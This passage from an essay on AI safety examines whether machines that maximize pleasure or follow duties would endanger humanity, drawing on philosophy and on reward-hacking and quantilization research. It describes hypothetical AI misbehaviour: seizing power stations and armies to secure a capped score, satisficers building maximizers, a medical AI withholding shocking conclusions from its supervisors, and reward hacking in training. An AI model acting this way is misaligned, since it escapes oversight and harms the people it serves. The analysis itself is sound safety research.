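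We have no reason to expect the trip to cause more deaths than it prevents. But if causing a death is much worse than saving a life is good, an equal number of each doesn't justify the trip. If we stay at home, accidents will still happen, but we will only have allowed them, which most deontologists consider less bad than causing them.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to a sealed box containing a pair of magic dice. Anyone who shakes it gets a dollar, but a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. Most deontologists would say we should leave the box alone, yet going shopping seems to be like shaking it.

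They treat the conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge deontology. The response they find most promising is to accept a demanding duty to improve the very long-term future, so that our actions do far more good than harm. A person might fulfill this duty by giving away a lot of money, but a very powerful machine would have to steer the whole future, so deontology would also lead it to large-scale optimization.

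Unruh offers another answer in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), arguing that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, other things being equal, when the behavior doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance. A trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any particular person as to kill them, so the constraint doesn't rule it out. It doesn't rule out shaking the box either, if the person who might die and the person who might live come from the same group with the same odds. But if only Ann could be killed and only Bob could be saved, shaking the box raises Ann's risk and is still wrong.

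D'Alessandro thinks that Unruh's answer to the paralysis argument is correct, and a machine that followed it could do ordinary work. It is less clear whether Unruh's answer also defeats the argument against procreation. Someone who never exists faces no risk, while everyone who exists will suffer something, and philosophers disagree about whether creating a person therefore increases that person's risk. So deontological machines could still be dangerous even if the paralysis argument fails.

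### Turning duties into a score

A machine that follows duties could still be a maximizer, and maximizing may be what makes a hedonic machine dangerous. Philosophers such as James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have shown how to "consequentialize" theories of duty, that is, to rewrite them as instructions to bring about the highest-ranked outcome. This works by including who did what in the description of each outcome. A theory that forbids killing one person to save five, for example, ranks "I kill one person and five survive" below "Five people drown."

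MacAskill and Mogensen use such a ranking in their own argument. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they give each outcome a number for how strongly moral reasons favor it, and say an uncertain agent should choose the action whose outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by probability.

Nearly any moral theory can be written as something to maximize, so maximizing alone can't explain why a machine is dangerous. A machine that scored 1 point for sitting still and 0 for anything else would be a maximizer, but it would be harmless if all it did was sit. The danger depends partly on which outcome the machine ranks highest and how much it would have to change the world to reach it. A theory of duty rewritten as something to maximize still takes account of who did what, which a hedonic objective ignores.

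It also doesn't follow that two machines are equally safe because they give the same verdicts in familiar cases. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a case in which you are driving to save five people from drowning, and the only way to reach them in time is to run over someone on a narrow path. Suppose one machine scores each death it allows at −1 and each killing at −10, while a second scores each killing at −100:

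| Situation | Killing scored at −10 | Killing scored at −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Five people are drowning | Stops | Stops |
| Eleven people are drowning | Drives on | Stops |
| Five are drowning, and the person has a 60% chance of getting clear | Drives on | Stops |

Both machines agree with ordinary deontologists about the original case, so a test of that case alone could not distinguish them. If still more people were drowning, the second machine would also drive on.

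A finite penalty can also be outweighed by other things the machine values. Suppose the machine adds up pleasure on JEREMY's scale and subtracts 10 points for each person it kills. Killing all eight billion people painlessly subtracts 80 billion points and loses the 6.4 billion that their somewhat pleasurable lives would have added. If each blissful mind it creates adds 1.6 points, the machine will reject this plan when it can create only ten billion of them but accept it when it can create more than 54 billion.

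An infinite penalty would solve this problem but would stop the machine from doing anything. As D'Alessandro explains, nearly every act has some small chance of seriously harming someone, and the machine would have to refuse every such risk. Its designers could instead forbid only the acts whose risk was above some limit. But if every available act exceeded the limit, the rule would give the machine no reason to prefer killing a thousand people to causing human extinction.

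### Training agents on rival theories

Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning have to turn duties into scores. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024) describes training language-model agents with moral rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A utilitarian reward can be the players' combined earnings, while a rule-based one can penalize a player for defecting against someone who has just cooperated.

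The agents learned both kinds of strategy, and the rule-based ones carried over better to four other games. The payoffs may help explain why. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player earns nothing. Cooperating instead of defecting then always raises the combined earnings by 2, so a utilitarian agent can succeed by cooperating every time, without learning to add up the players' earnings. That habit would fail in a game where a different move produced the highest total. A rule against betraying cooperators refers only to the moves, so it needs less adjustment.

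An agent that adds up its penalties over many rounds belongs in the middle row of the earlier table, because it minimizes its own wrongs, whenever they occur. This may never matter in a simple game, where betraying someone now seldom prevents several betrayals later, but it could in a wider world. If each wrong carries a 1-point penalty and the agent discounts later penalties by half, it will commit one wrong now to avoid five later, because the five later wrongs count for 2.5 points. Good behavior in the game therefore doesn't rule out the behavior that D'Alessandro fears.

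*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also starts from a formula for what an agent values. The researchers calculated the best moves for a selfish player and a morally motivated one in a version of the same game, then trained GPT-4o on examples of those moves.

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, used moral dilemmas instead of games. They took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason about which action utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics each favored. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-3-4B, a small language model, to reason and choose according to one theory. On unfamiliar dilemmas, training for utilitarianism raised the model's utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964, and training for deontology raised its deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657.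 Training for virtue ethics was ineffective.

These scores compare how well the model's choices fit each of the three theories, so they are not percentages of correct answers. A setting in the formula called the temperature determines how much small differences count. If a model's choices agree with utilitarianism 80% of the time and with each of the other theories 60% of the time, its utilitarian score is 0.38 at a temperature of 1 and 0.96 at a temperature of 0.05. The results show that developers can push a small model toward a chosen theory, more easily for some theories than others, but not which theory is safer.

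Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, did measure safety, in the sense of refusing harmful requests. They started with a version of Mistral-7B, another small model, that they had trained only to be helpful. More than 90% of its answers to a set of harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained copies of it, each on responses that a larger model had revised according to one of four sets of principles. Three sets came from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth described an assistant subordinate to humans.

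All four kinds of training made the model much safer. When the training covered many kinds of harmful request, the virtue-ethics model was safest, the subordinate model was least safe, and the consequentialist and deontological models did not differ significantly. The order changed when the safety examples covered only one kind of harm. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was significantly safer than the others. But it did worse than the deontological and virtue-ethics models in a test of whether narrowly trained models would refuse to spread misinformation. Even the worst of the narrowly trained models gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

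The models also partly adopted the theories they were trained on. When Del Pinal and colleagues asked about 360 statements of moral belief, consequentialist training made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and deontological training did the reverse. But the safety test could not show where the theories would lead a powerful agent because, as Del Pinal and colleagues note, all reasonable theories tend to recommend the same kind of response to these requests. A utilitarian and a Kantian would both refuse to help someone build a weapon. The subordinate model's poor result is also weak evidence about whether it would let people switch it off, which might be the main advantage of an obedient machine.

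*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) questions whether current agents are consistent enough to follow any moral theory. It notes that language models typically give different verdicts when researchers ask them about the same dilemma repeatedly, and that small changes in wording make the verdicts vary more. Such an agent does not reliably maximize pleasure or obey a duty, whichever theory its developers chose. Training it to be more consistent would make a good theory more useful, but it would also increase the danger from a theory that could lead to extinction in a way nobody had noticed.

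## Does hedonism add a danger of its own?

Other moral theories can also lead a powerful machine to disaster, but hedonism might make matters worse. To isolate what hedonism contributes, suppose that a machine can measure pleasure perfectly in any mind, including kinds that nobody has built yet. This rules out errors such as counting a smiley face as a happy person or filling a galaxy with computers that feel nothing.

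Even perfect measurement of pleasure would leave some moral questions open. For example, the machine could maximize total or average pleasure, and it could judge actions by their actual or likely results. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism*, call these unsettled choices the "free variables" of consequentialism. We assume here that the machine follows total hedonism, which adds up the pleasure of every mind and subtracts the displeasure.

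Total hedonism has four features that could make it dangerous in a powerful machine. To find out whether they are unique to hedonism, we can compare it with three other goals: making as many paperclips as possible, satisfying the preferences that people alive today have about their own lives, and vaccinating every living person against malaria. A machine could complete the last goal.

### Four features of total hedonism

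**Value adds up without limit.** If a galaxy of blissful minds is good, each further galaxy of them adds as much value as the first. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, accepts that promoting well-being is a never-ending enterprise, and replies that the theory only requires an agent to choose the best option available at the time. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody could ever do their duty, but a machine that always chose the best available option would never stop looking for more matter to use.

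Paperclips add up in the same way, but the vaccination program ends once about eight billion people have had their doses. People's preferences about their own lives fall somewhere in between, since most people would want far less than the machine could provide, though a few might want a galaxy each.

**It does not matter whose pleasure it is.** Utilitarians count the well-being of any being, human or not, at any place or time. This is part of the theory's appeal, because it rules out ignoring foreigners or animals, but it also lets one being's pleasure make up for another's pain. Eggleston retells the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Nobody can free Jones without interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Suppose waiting for the match to end would reduce Jones's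 pleasure by a million units, and the interruption would reduce each viewer's by one. With more than a million viewers, leaving Jones there until the match ends produces more total pleasure.

A machine that can create minds could go further and replace Jones with someone who enjoys life more. For a machine that maximizes paperclips, one paperclip is likewise as good as another. But satisfying Bob's preferences about his life does nothing to satisfy Ann's, just as an extra dose of vaccine for Bob can't make up for not vaccinating Ann. And a machine that counts only people alive today can't do better by replacing either of them with someone easier to please.

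**A machine could produce pleasure without the friends, food and work that people usually get it from.** In *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, Bostrom (2014) described ways to do this with fewer computing resources, besides leaving out memory and language. The machine could look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, or have many minds share most of the same machinery.

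The paperclip-maximizer can take similar shortcuts, because a paperclip counts even if there is no paper for it to hold. Preferences about one's own life are harder to satisfy this way, because they are often about what really happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes an imaginary machine that feeds people a stream of enjoyable illusions. Hare, a utilitarian who counted preferences instead of pleasure, thought his theory had the advantage of being able to give weight to people's wish to live normally instead of being plugged in. Railton (1984) discusses a similar device and notes that most people rebel at the idea, because they care about what they actually do and are.

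**Hedonism forbids no act in itself.** Crimes, betrayals and broken promises matter only for their effects. The other three goals share this feature. The vaccinating machine could complete its task by killing everyone who refused the vaccine. A machine that satisfied preferences could harm some people because the majority's preferences outweighed theirs.

The paperclip-maximizer therefore has all four features, so they do not make hedonism uniquely dangerous. Removing one of them would not necessarily make a pleasure-maximizer safe, either. If the machine counted only people alive today, it would have no reason to replace them, but it might still keep them lying on the ground in bliss. If it counted only pleasure in lives that included memory and friendship, it would have to build larger minds, but it might still prefer those minds to ours. A limit on how much pleasure counted would eventually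 stop it from expanding, but perhaps after it had replaced us. A ban on killing would protect people from direct attack, but the machine might still take the resources their descendants would have needed.

### What hedonism adds

Many theories other than hedonism also raise the prospect of replacement. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) asks how we should divide resources if future AI systems could get far more well-being from them than humans could. Total utilitarianism implies that we should give the AI systems everything. According to Hong, so does every existing theory that judges worlds only by the well-being in them, if we assume we should always bring about the best world. Hong proposes a new theory of value to avoid this result.

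*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, explains why ignoring such minds would not be a satisfactory solution. If they could benefit enormously from resources, ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe, but respecting those interests naively could be disastrous for humanity.

Hedonism does affect what might replace us. If pleasure is enough for well-being, our successors could be the stripped-down minds that Bostrom described, whereas they would need knowledge and friends if well-being required them. People who would be content to leave the universe to wiser and kinder beings may not want to leave it to such minds.

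Unlike paperclip-counting, hedonism also has sincere supporters. A committed hedonist might build a pleasure-maximizer on purpose and see nothing to correct, whereas a company whose machine was turning everything into paperclips would know that something had gone wrong. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that many people involved in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, and that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a cosmos of blissful AIs. Leaning towards a theory is weak evidence that someone would act on its most extreme implication. But better engineering would not remove the risk, because it does not depend on a technical mistake.

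A pleasure-maximizer is much better than a paperclip-maximizer in one respect, because it counts human suffering as a loss. If it can't build better minds than ours, it has a reason to cure diseases and relieve pain. A paperclip-maximizer has that reason only if healthy people make more paperclips.

### When the measurement is right

We can separate the effects of accuracy and optimization strength by considering four machines with hedonic objectives:

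| | Weak optimizer | Strong optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate objective | It recommends some injustices, such as leaving Jones in pain until the match ends, but people can refuse. | It replaces people with minds that get more pleasure from the same matter. |
| Inaccurate objective | It gives flattering or mistaken advice, but people can notice and correct it. | It fills the universe with smiley faces or computers that feel nothing. |

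Measuring pleasure better mostly improves what a weak machine does. The machine stops flattering people, and the only remaining problems are the injustices that critics of utilitarianism have always complained about. With a strong machine, better measurement matters enormously to a hedonist, because the universe ends up full of pleasure instead of worthless, but it does not save anyone alive today.

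The theory of value therefore matters most when the machine optimizes strongly and its objective accurately captures the theory. The outcome then depends on what the theory values. A machine would not replace us, for example, if it accurately followed a theory on which humanity's survival mattered more than any amount of new pleasure. If the objective is badly inaccurate, choosing a better theory may not help, because the machine isn't really following the theory.

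Accuracy could make a strong machine more dangerous. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, imagines a machine that finds that every being capable of feeling has more suffering than pleasure in its life. The highest possible total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, so the machine would try to exterminate them all. Most people say they are happy, and a machine that believed them would leave them alive, but Haggstrom suggests that evolution may have given us delusions about this.

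### Is the best outcome a danger?

A hedonist can reply that if total hedonism is true, a strong optimizer that pursues pleasure accurately brings about the best possible outcome, so calling it a danger assumes that the theory is false.

In one sense, calling something a danger does not assume that it would be unjustified. A loaded gun is a danger to the person it points at, whether or not the shot would be justified. Still, the hedonist can fairly ask why we should avoid this danger if the result would be so good.

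In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave an answer that does not require hedonism to be false. He suggested letting the machine turn almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium while reserving a small part, such as the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. This would leave about a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium, so the reserve would reduce the total pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion. Bostrom was inclined to prefer this option. He acknowledged that people who prefer it are not unconditionally committed to putting morality first, but thought they could still give morality great weight.

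Haggstrom doubts that last claim, because the choice affects only the Milky Way and what happens in other galaxies seems irrelevant. The reserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Haggstrom compares the appeal to fractions to justifying a murder by pointing out that more than seven billion other people are still alive. If total hedonism is true, this objection is correct, because a given amount of pleasure matters just as much however much exists elsewhere. Yet Haggstrom shares Bostrom's intuitive preference for the reserve.

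D'Alessandro gives a more general reason to choose a safe machine over a moral one when the two conflict. We can usually reverse a safety measure but not human extinction. So even people who would accept whatever a truly moral machine did should wait until they have removed as much doubt as possible about whether the machine they have is following the right principles.

D'Alessandro points out that we would have to be confident of four things: that we had chosen the correct rules, that training had instilled them, that the machine could apply them, and that it could approximate them well when it could not apply them directly. If we were 90% sure of each, and the possible errors were independent, we would be only about 66% sure of all four. Assuming that the machine measures pleasure perfectly removes some of this uncertainty, but real designers would have to verify that assumption.

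D'Alessandro also questions whether moral reasons always outweigh other reasons. In an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, Andrea can attend a distant college that is important to her plans or study near home, where she could support her struggling family. Morality may favor staying, but it could still be reasonable for her to go. Similarly, people might have good reasons to prevent human extinction even if it were morally best. Extinction would end their long-term plans, for example, and human history. And if there are no moral truths, there is no correct moral theory for the machine to follow, but people still have practical reasons to protect their future.

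Finally, we might owe humanity a kind of loyalty. D'Alessandro cites Bernard Williams, who imagined wise and benevolent aliens concluding that our part of the universe would never improve unless they removed us. Williams thought it would be right to resist them, even if their reasoning was impartial.

A convinced hedonist can reject the arguments from loyalty and from Andrea's choice, since both give weight to things that hedonists don't value for their own sake. The argument from irreversibility is harder to dismiss, because it requires only some doubt. Suppose a designer thinks there is a small chance *q* that hedonism is false. Suppose also that, if it is false, losing humanity would be one millionth as bad as a universe of hedonium would be good if hedonism were true. The reserve is then worth its cost if

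*q* × 10⁻⁶ > (1 − *q*) × 10⁻¹¹

which is true when *q* is more than about one in 100,000. Few philosophers are that sure of anything in ethics. The calculation puts two moral theories on a single scale, however, and there is no agreed way to do that. A hedonist could insist that losing eight billion people is far less than a millionth as bad.

D'Alessandro thinks safety comes first only when the risk of catastrophe is large enough, as it clearly is with a machine that would replace everyone. A machine that killed five people to perfect a technology that would dramatically improve human life might be unsafe, but it does not automatically follow that nobody should build it.

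Designers would also have to build the reserve or the delay into the machine, because a machine that maximized only total pleasure would never choose the reserve and would have no reason to wait for people who doubted hedonism.

### A standard of rightness or a way of deciding?

Utilitarianism itself gives hedonists another reason to hesitate before giving a machine a hedonic objective. Critics had long complained that people could not use the theory, or that trying to use it would lead to paradoxes. Bales (1971) replied in *Act-utilitarianism* that an account of what makes acts right need not be a procedure for deciding what to do, and Cloos later made a version of this reply about robots.

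Eggleston summarizes what might happen if everyone tried to maximize well-being all the time. People would favor their own interests, abandon shared plans whenever another option looked slightly better, and lose the honesty, loyalty and affection that make life go well. The result would be "slow and selfish decision-making conducted by uncoordinated moral deficients". Many utilitarians therefore recommend making decisions by something close to ordinary morality, which they expect to produce more well-being than constant calculation would.

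Railton develops the same idea by distinguishing two kinds of hedonism about one's own life. A subjective hedonist tries to work out which act will bring the most happiness. Objective hedonism requires only that one's acts actually bring the most happiness, however one chooses them. Aiming at happiness can bring less of it, just as a tennis player may win more matches by thinking less about winning. Railton then makes the same distinction for consequentialism, which concerns the good of everyone. Railton's own list of goods includes knowledge, autonomy and beauty as well as happiness.

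Railton imagines an extreme case in which an all-knowing demon punishes humanity unless people follow Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Their theory could still be true, because whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether people should adopt it.

The same distinction applies to machines. A hedonist could refuse to build a pleasure-maximizer because they expect a machine with ordinary moral commitments to produce more pleasure. This would be sensible if they feared that the maximizer might measure pleasure badly.

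It matters whether the designers build the hedonic standard into the machine. Railton's "sophisticated hedonist" can love a friend for the friend's own sake, but would act differently if the friendship were incompatible with the happiest life available. A machine built on this pattern might keep its promises and protect people for years, then stop doing both once it could produce more pleasure that way. To prevent this, its designers would have to leave the hedonic standard out of the machine altogether, so that it valued people's safety without needing a further reason.

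Human hedonists rarely care only about pleasure. Shulman and colleagues compare machines designed to implement one ethical theory with people who hold the same explicit principles. A person who believes in total hedonism probably also loves particular people and hates the thought of killing. Human followers already have these restraints, so nobody has to write them into the theory, but a machine built from the theory alone would lack them.

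### Hare's archangel

The usual case for deciding by ordinary morality rests on human limitations. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) asked what would happen without those limitations, and divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles learned growing up, and feel bad when they break them. At the critical level, they examine all the details of a situation and look for a judgment they could accept whichever person's position they occupied. Hare argued that critical thinking leads to the same judgments as act utilitarianism.

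People need the intuitive level because they often lack time and information, and because they "cook" their reasoning to suit themselves. Someone in trouble can easily conclude that a lie would do much good and little harm. For the same reason, Hare did not think rare exceptions were a good argument against a principle. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to always wear one.

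Hare then described an archangel, a being with "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses". It could see at once what each possible act would lead to, so it could always think critically and would not need general principles or good habits. At the other extreme is a person who cannot think critically and has to take every principle from others. Hare thought that we all resemble both to some degree and have to judge how far to trust ourselves to think like archangels, at the risk of becoming fallen ones if we overestimate ourselves.

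Hare thought that the better a mind is at thinking, the less it needs rules. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Helm feared that greater ability would make a machine's calculations more dangerous. On both views, a more capable mind will come closer to the best outcome by its own standard, but the writers disagree about whether that standard is correct.

Hare held that the right thing for us to do is whatever his archangel would judge to be right, so the archangel has the correct standard by definition. It could only make errors of calculation, and greater ability removes those. But we can't settle by definition what a machine will value, and if its standard is wrong, greater ability only makes it better at pursuing the wrong outcome. The archangel also only has to reach a judgment, whereas a powerful machine might act on its judgment before anyone could object.

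Rules can therefore protect people from a bad standard as well as from bad calculation. A driver who cares only about himself will usually stop at red lights, because he can't be sure what is coming. With an archangel's knowledge, he would know when running the light would injure a pedestrian but not him. This would make him more dangerous, and even more knowledge would not help unless he also came to care about pedestrians.

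A convinced hedonist will think the accurate pleasure-maximizer is like Hare's archangel and needs no rules about killing. Someone who doubts hedonism will think the maximizer is like the selfish driver, because it knows exactly when killing people would serve its goal.

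## Does a weaker optimizer make a hedonic objective safe?

If a pleasure-maximizer is dangerous because it optimizes strongly, then the same hedonic objective should be safe with a weaker optimizer. Designers can weaken the optimizer by letting it settle for a good enough outcome, capping its score, having it choose at random among good options, or keeping it close to behavior that people already trust.

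### Settling for good enough

To satisfice is to accept an option that meets some standard instead of looking for the best one. Lucas and Comstock want machines to satisfice happiness. They argue that people have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that machines have the same duties as people. They reject giving machines an extra duty to defer to human judgment because that judgment is prone to prejudice and bias.

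Their imagined machine, HedonMed, looks after patients. It finds every course of action that is good enough and acts on one. It overrides a patient's wishes on the rare occasions when the patient's welfare requires it. If it runs short of time or information, it falls back on ordinary moral rules.

Lucas and Comstock consider an action good enough if it makes some people happier and nobody unhappy. This standard would forbid creating ten billion blissful minds if doing so made everyone alive miserable. But it would also forbid most ordinary decisions, since even a reminder to take medicine may annoy the patient. Lucas and Comstock depart from it themselves when they say a doctor should leave Paul in mild pain so that Peter can have the medicine he needs to survive. The standard also permits some drastic plans, such as putting everyone on a drip that made them blissful immediately, because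 this would make people happier and nobody unhappy.

Lucas and Comstock expect HedonMed to avoid announcing any decision so shocking that everyone would agree to unplug it. They see this as staying in step with the surrounding culture, but a machine that withholds its conclusions until people will accept them is hard to supervise. They also conclude that such machines will have only the duty "to produce the greatest good", which is again a maximizing objective.

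A designer could use a numerical target instead. Suppose a program planning an evening for ten people accepts any plan that scores at least 8. A dinner party that scores 9 meets the target, but so does the plan for ten billion minds, which scores 3.2 billion. The target doesn't rank one above the other. If the program takes the first acceptable plan it finds, its safety depends on the order in which it checks plans.

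### Turning into a maximizer

The blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer may have a reason to turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer will on average achieve at least as much of a goal as a satisficer in the same position. If working out a good plan is hard and becoming a maximizer is easy, then becoming one is a convenient way for the satisficer to reach its target.

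One reader gave a game-show example that works equally well with units of pleasure. A machine's goal is an expected score of at least 9. It gets 8 if it loses a coin toss. If it wins, it can take 9 immediately or refuse and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so its expected score before the toss is 8.5, which is below the target. Refusing the 9, as a maximizer would, raises the expected score to 9. The machine can therefore reach its target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

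Other readers correctly replied that a satisficer already on course to reach its target has no reason to change. But it also has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer, because that would meet the target too. It could also build a maximizer to do the work, and that maximizer might keep going long after the target was reached.

### Capping the score

An AI can also meet a target for the expected score by taking a gamble that will almost certainly produce nothing. A one-in-a-billion chance of ten billion points has an expected score of 10, which meets a target of 8. Designers can prevent this by capping the score of each outcome at 8, which makes the gamble nearly worthless. The cap also removes the reason to keep creating minds once the total score reaches 8.

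But a machine with a capped score still maximizes its expected score, which is roughly the cap multiplied by its chance of reaching the cap. It therefore always gains by becoming more certain of reaching it, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Suppose designers replace JEREMY's three likelihoods with exact probabilities and set the cap at 8 billion, the total if everyone alive has a somewhat pleasurable life. The machine has a 99% chance of reaching the cap if it leaves people in charge, and a 99.9% chance if it first takes control of their power stations and armies. If it scores nothing when it fails, taking control raises its expected score from 7.92 billion to 7.992 billion. That gain of 72 million equals the score for 72 million somewhat pleasurable lives. The machine could also create pleasure elsewhere to offset any distress it caused, because the cap applies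 only to the total.

Designers could say that a 99% chance is enough, but then the machine is a satisficer again and may still choose to take control. If they required it to keep its expected score above the target forever, it might blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, so that no bad news could lower its estimate, as one participant points out in the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Subtracting points for the resources the machine uses would be more promising, because it would stop when the penalty for pursuing more certainty exceeded the gain. The designers would have to set the penalty high enough to outweigh a gain of 72 million points.

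### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a different way to avoid extremes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal, which Taylor presented at a workshop in 2016.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each action in a given situation. It ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a combined probability of *q*. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

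Let γ(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, and Q(*a*) its probability in the quantilizer. The probabilities of the actions that the quantilizer keeps add up to *q*, so it has to divide each of them by *q* to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of zero. An action on the boundary may get something in between, so for every action

Q(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*) / *q*

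Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that the action does, measured in any way that never goes below zero. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the machine imitated people. Suppose *q* is 0.01 and people would cause some disaster in one case out of a million. The quantilizer will cause it in at most one case out of ten thousand, and will reach that limit only if all the disastrous actions are in the top 1%. The limit holds for every kind of harm, including kinds the designers have never thought of. Taylor also showed that no other method with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

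Consider again the machine that chooses among 100,000 plans, where 90,000 change nothing, 9,999 make people happier, and one gets the top score by sedating everyone permanently. If the trusted distribution gives every plan the same probability, the results are:

| Fraction *q* | Chance of sedation | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 |
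| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | −0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 10 | −9.10 |
| Maximizer | Certain | −100 |

The best choice of *q* gives an expected value of 0.99, whereas the penalty on changing the probabilities, used to illustrate Goldilocks' law, gives at most about 0.55. Under that penalty, the machine increases a plan's probability more the higher the plan scores, so sedation gains the most. A quantilizer increases the probabilities of all the plans it keeps by the same factor. But the example favors the quantilizer, because exactly a tenth of the plans belong in the top group. With *q* at 0.5, the expected value would be only 0.20, and designers who don't know the true values can't tell which *q* is best.

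Taylor's proposal also addresses the worry that an AI might build a maximizer. A quantilizer will seldom do this if people seldom do, even if it would be an excellent way to reach the goal. How much this protects us depends on people's habits. In a company whose staff hand difficult jobs to AI agents every day, delegating to a strong optimizer would be an ordinary action, so a quantilizer might do it too.

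### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee applies to a single decision. If a machine makes 10,000 separate decisions, a one-in-a-million risk each time adds up to about a 1% chance of at least one disaster. If the risk each time is one in ten thousand, the chance is 63%.

A quantilizer can do much more harm when a disaster takes several steps and it chooses each step separately. Suppose the disaster takes three steps, and people independently take each one 1% of the time, so they complete all three in one case out of a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could take all three every time, if each step scores highest when it comes up. With *n* separate choices, the limit on harm rises from 1/*q* to (1/*q*)ⁿ times the baseline.

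Designers could have the machine choose a whole plan at once, which restores the original limit. But the machine then selects from the top 1% only once, however long the plan is. A plan of thousands of steps would have to look, as a whole, like something a person might do about one time in a hundred.

### Hidden costs and hidden benefits

MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. The trip to the supermarket in the paralysis argument may be an example, since it could eventually cause some deaths and prevent about as many. With *q* at 0.01, the expected number of deaths caused could rise a hundredfold without violating the inequality, which doesn't guarantee that the machine would prevent any.

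Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. Carey divides an action's true value into the score the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. If the hidden part can only make an action worse than its score, and it lowers the value of people's own actions by at most *k* on average, then the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus *k*/*q*. If *k* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.01, the expected true value could be up to 2 points below the expected score.

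If the hidden part can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Large hidden benefits in what people do could cancel out large hidden harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harms but lose the benefits. This should worry someone who values autonomy as well as pleasure, because people's choices can create or destroy a great deal of autonomy.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulations with misleading scores. One rewarded a car for being far to the right when the goal was to reach a finish line. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward when the goal was to travel. The third was a pinball game that let a player score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Programs that maximized the scores exploited these flaws in all three simulations, and the quantilizers did better at the intended tasks.

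The quantilizers had less success against plain imitation of human players. With the hopping robot, choosing from the top 1% of human attempts worked much better than copying all of them. In the other two simulations, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in pinball, the only one where the theory gave them a guarantee. Carey had recordings of only 380 pinball games, so the top 1% was about four games. Weakening the optimizer reduced cheating in these tests, but most of the benefit might have come from copying people.

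### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models usually limit optimization with a penalty. As Kwa and colleagues explain, the model in training maximizes

expected reward − β × D(new policy ‖ reference policy)

where D is the KL divergence, the reference policy is typically the model as it was before this training, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this rule, which changes the probabilities in the same way as the penalty in Goldilocks' law, with 1/β as the optimization pressure. There is no fixed limit like the quantilizer's 1/*q*. If an error in the reward is large enough, a response that was almost impossible can become likely, which is why heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty.

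Experiments have produced mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training a language model to get high scores from a judge, another language model. The researchers tried no penalty and penalties of four sizes, the largest a hundred times the smallest. Reward hacking was similar in every case, according to scores from a more trustworthy judge. Gao and colleagues had also found that the penalty did not measurably improve their gold scores.

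A penalty that keeps a model close to a reference policy is of limited use if that policy is poor. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), staying close to a poor reference policy keeps the new policy poor, while relaxing the penalty lets it exploit errors in the reward. In an example from *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was making a model cheat less often, but a stronger penalty removed this improvement and cut the model's accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

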